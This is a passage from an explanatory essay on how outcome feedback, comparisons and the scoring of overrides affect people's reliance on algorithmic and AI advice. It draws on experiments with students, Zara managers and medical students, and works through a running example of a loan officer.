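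In one experiment, 162 students could ask for the algorithm's answer by waiting one second. They asked on about 8% of the easier images and between 30% and 40% of the harder ones. Half of the students saw a summary after each block of 80 images, showing their own accuracy on each kind of image and how often they had asked. Overall, the summaries did not change how often students asked. But among students who had practised only on easier images, those who saw summaries asked less often (15% of the time, compared with 24%). The researchers suggest that these students may have used the summaries to track their own improvement.

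In the next experiment, all 65 students also saw the algorithm's score next to their own. Half of them were also told that always using the algorithm on harder images would give them a score of about 70%. After each block, this half also learned how much better or worse they would have done by doing so, a simple kind of counterfactual feedback. They asked for help on 56% of the harder images, compared with 47% for the other students, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored above 65% on the harder images in more blocks, 4.2 out of six compared with 3.3. Because they got the hint and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

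People may need to learn how accurate they are before information about an algorithm is much use to them. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast share prices 30 days ahead. Every student learned the algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% for a good algorithm and 18.4% for a bad one. Some first practised on ten shares, then saw either their own errors or both their own and the algorithm's. Their own errors averaged about 8%. The table shows how often they later chose the algorithm's forecast over their own.

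| What participants knew | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's average error only | 62% | 48% |
| Also their own errors in practice | 48% | 20% |
| Also the algorithm's errors in practice | 55% | 28% |

Without practice, the students barely distinguished between the two algorithms. After seeing their own errors, they relied less on both, and much less on the bad one. They still used the bad one too much. Those who had practised had final average errors of 7.8% and 8.0%, although their own first forecasts had been off by only 6.6% and 7.1%.

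The last row of the table also shows how a small sample can mislead people. On the ten practice shares, the bad algorithm's error happened to be only 10.1%, and students who saw this used the algorithm more than those who knew only its long-run error. A lender that shows its officers 14 test loans could mislead them in the same way, which is another reason to give the range.

### A comparison that managers could interpret

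The best evidence from real work comes from the clothing chain Zara, where a system recommended price cuts during clearance sales and managers made the final decision. The system was designed to maximise revenue, while managers were accustomed to clearing stock. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that managers of franchised stores followed the system's recommendations only 46.4% of the time in the winter 2010 sales.

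In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers how much revenue their sales had earned so far, as a percentage of what the stock would have earned at full price. This made no significant difference. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week and type of product in the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to managers of Zara-owned stores.

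The researchers' explanation is that managers couldn't tell whether a revenue figure on its own was good or bad. Similarly, a loan officer who is told that 85% of the people she refused would have repaid can't judge that figure unless she also knows that the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 83.3%.

This wasn't a randomised trial, since Zara changed the screen for everybody at once. The comparison managers had also helped to improve the system, so they may have differed from the franchise managers in other ways. The benchmark was last year's result, which does not show what would have happened this year under the system's prices. A manager could beat it and still do worse than the system would have.

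### Whether the effect outlasts the feedback

Tse and colleagues gave no results during the main task, so what people had learned in practice kept influencing them through 20 more forecasts, but the whole experiment took less than an hour. Jones and colleagues measured how much people relied on a chatbot for the question immediately after the last feedback. At Zara, managers kept following more of the system's advice for at least three further sales seasons, but the benchmark stayed on their screens throughout.

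*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* reports that outcome feedback increased people's trust in the AI more reliably than explanations of its predictions did, but improved their accuracy very little. Users can therefore come to trust an AI more without getting better at telling its good advice from bad.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students different kinds of AI support for diagnosis. One group learned after every case whether their own decision and the AI's had been correct. All the students then diagnosed 30 cases without the AI, which tested what remained after the support ended. Cabitza and Vicente interpret their results as showing that what students learn depends on the kind of support they get.

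However, the correct answer was "positive" in all 30 cases, so a student who had merely become more inclined to say "positive" would score as well as one who had learned the right criterion. The test also measures diagnosis without the AI. It is still an open question whether users know when to trust an AI some weeks after the feedback stops.

### Showing people estimated outcomes

No published experiment seems to have shown users, after they overrode an AI's advice, an estimate of what would have happened if they had followed it. The closest is a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), which showed estimates before the decision. It asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with advice from an AI that was right about eight of them. Some participants also saw the AI's prediction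 of the financial result of lending and of refusing. The study measured how often people followed the advice and how often their decisions were right.

Participants who saw the predictions followed wrong advice 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for those who saw only the advice. The study was small, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the difference came from cases where the AI predicted a loss from lending. Overall accuracy was about 66% in every group.

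Zara's system similarly recalculated its revenue forecast when a manager entered a different price, so the manager could compare the two forecasts. Managers still often overrode the system, though the study did not test this feature separately. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary of the Zara research by the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, suggests dashboards that compare forecasts for different actions. Nobody has yet tested this suggestion.

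In both cases the estimates came from the system that gave the advice, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to judge that system. Suppose the lender fills in the missing outcomes with the AI's own predictions. The AI recommended lending to all 140 refused applicants, so the scoreboard would count them all as good customers and show the AI as right in 158 of the 200 disagreements, or 79%. The figure would be the same however many of the 140 would really have repaid.

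A second model trained on the same files would probably share many of the AI's blind spots. The lender can avoid this by basing its estimates on real test loans or other lenders' records. If it has neither, it can show the officer the range of 9% to 79% that the files allow, so she at least knows that she can't infer the rest from her 70% success rate.

### When people see the AI make mistakes

The main objection to fuller feedback is that it will show users more of the AI's errors, which may put them off even a good system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies of this effect in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some saw the results of 15 forecasts made by themselves, by a statistical model or by both, and others saw none. Each person then chose whether their bonuses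 would depend on their own next ten forecasts or on the model's.

The model's average error was about 23 percentile points, compared with nearly 27 for people. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Confidence in the model fell from 3.0 to 2.6 on a five-point scale among people who saw both sets of results, while confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed. The pattern held in a task where people ranked American states by airline passengers and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs.

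Across the studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform. So showing an officer that the AI does better than she does may not be enough to make her use it.

However, the people in those studies who saw no results had no evidence against the model, whereas the loan officer already sees the AI make mistakes. It was wrong in 42 of the 60 disagreements whose results she can see. Showing her the results of all 200 disagreements would lower the AI's visible error rate on them from 70% to 31.5%. Showing her all 1,000 cases would raise its overall visible error rate from 15.8% to 23.9%, mainly because of the 120 good applicants whom both she and the AI refused. If she reacted like Dietvorst's participants,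 she might blame the AI for those refusals and forgive herself. Some of the resulting loss of trust would be warranted, though, because the AI is right about only 46% of the people it advises against.

Later evidence is mixed. In the Osaka experiment, students used the good algorithm less after practice, although their practice errors were larger than the algorithm's. Seeing its mistakes doesn't seem to explain the drop, because students who saw both its individual mistakes and their own did not use it less than those who saw only their own. The students had probably expected to forecast worse than they did.

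In the dot experiments, by contrast, among 73 students who had asked for help with an easier image early on, those who had seen more of the algorithm's mistakes did not clearly avoid it later. The researchers had told the students to expect it to be wrong 30% of the time, and suggest that this is why the mistakes did not put them off.

The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem, because the good assistant had never made a mistake before the last question.

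How much choice people have may also affect whether they use an algorithm. Dietvorst's participants in the student task had to choose one source for all ten forecasts, while an officer can use the AI for some applicants and not for others. According to Tse and colleagues, later work by Dietvorst's group found that people relied on an algorithm more when they could slightly adjust its forecasts. A lender therefore seems less likely to put officers off using the AI if it tells them its error rate in advance and lets them decide each case.

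### Lucky and unlucky results

Feedback on a single case can't show a loan officer whether she made a bad decision or a good one that turned out badly. Suppose she refuses ten people who each have an 80% chance of repaying. On average, lending to them would bring in 800 from eight repayments and lose 1,000 on two defaults, so she is right to refuse them all. But if each refusal were scored by whether that person would have repaid, eight of the ten would count as mistakes.

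The same flaw affects the 140 refused applicants. Lending to them would have earned only 1,400 in total, so the officer's 119 "mistakes" cost the lender about 12 each, though the applicants may have lost much more.

The lender can reduce this problem by asking the officer to write down each applicant's chance of repayment before she decides. It can then compare her estimates with the results for a group of applicants, such as the 14 test borrowers. This tests her judgment without calling any single refusal a mistake.

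### When overrides are scored

If an officer knows that her manager sees the scoreboard, she may stop overriding the AI even when she has good reason to override it. Recovered outcomes would let the lender blame her for refusing good applicants, and in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, that kind of blame makes people follow advice they would otherwise reject.

Suppose, as before, that a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer. Suppose also that if a loan officer refuses an applicant the AI recommended, and that applicant would have repaid, she receives blame five times as bad as losing the customer. For her, refusing a good applicant then counts as 6 (1 for the lost customer and 5 for the blame) and a default counts as 4. She will lend whenever the chance of default is at most 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, when the limit should be 20%. She would approve some people she believes are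 more likely than not to default, because the AI recommended them.

If she stopped overriding both the AI's approvals and its rejections, the lender would also lose the 60 loans that are its only evidence about people the AI advises against, and would need expensive test loans to replace them.

One precaution is to keep the scoreboard private, so that the officer can learn from it without having to defend it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca similarly argue that a company like Zara, which had chosen to let managers overrule the system, should help managers understand how the system can help them instead of imposing or monitoring compliance. Another precaution is to count bad advice that the officer followed as well as good advice that she rejected, so that agreeing with the AI isn't automatically safe.

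Comparative feedback doesn't lead everyone to follow the system more. After Zara added last year's figures, the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least raised their compliance by 15.3 percentage points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this may be chance, since people at either extreme tend to move back towards the average. The study can't show whether the advice the second group stopped following was bad.
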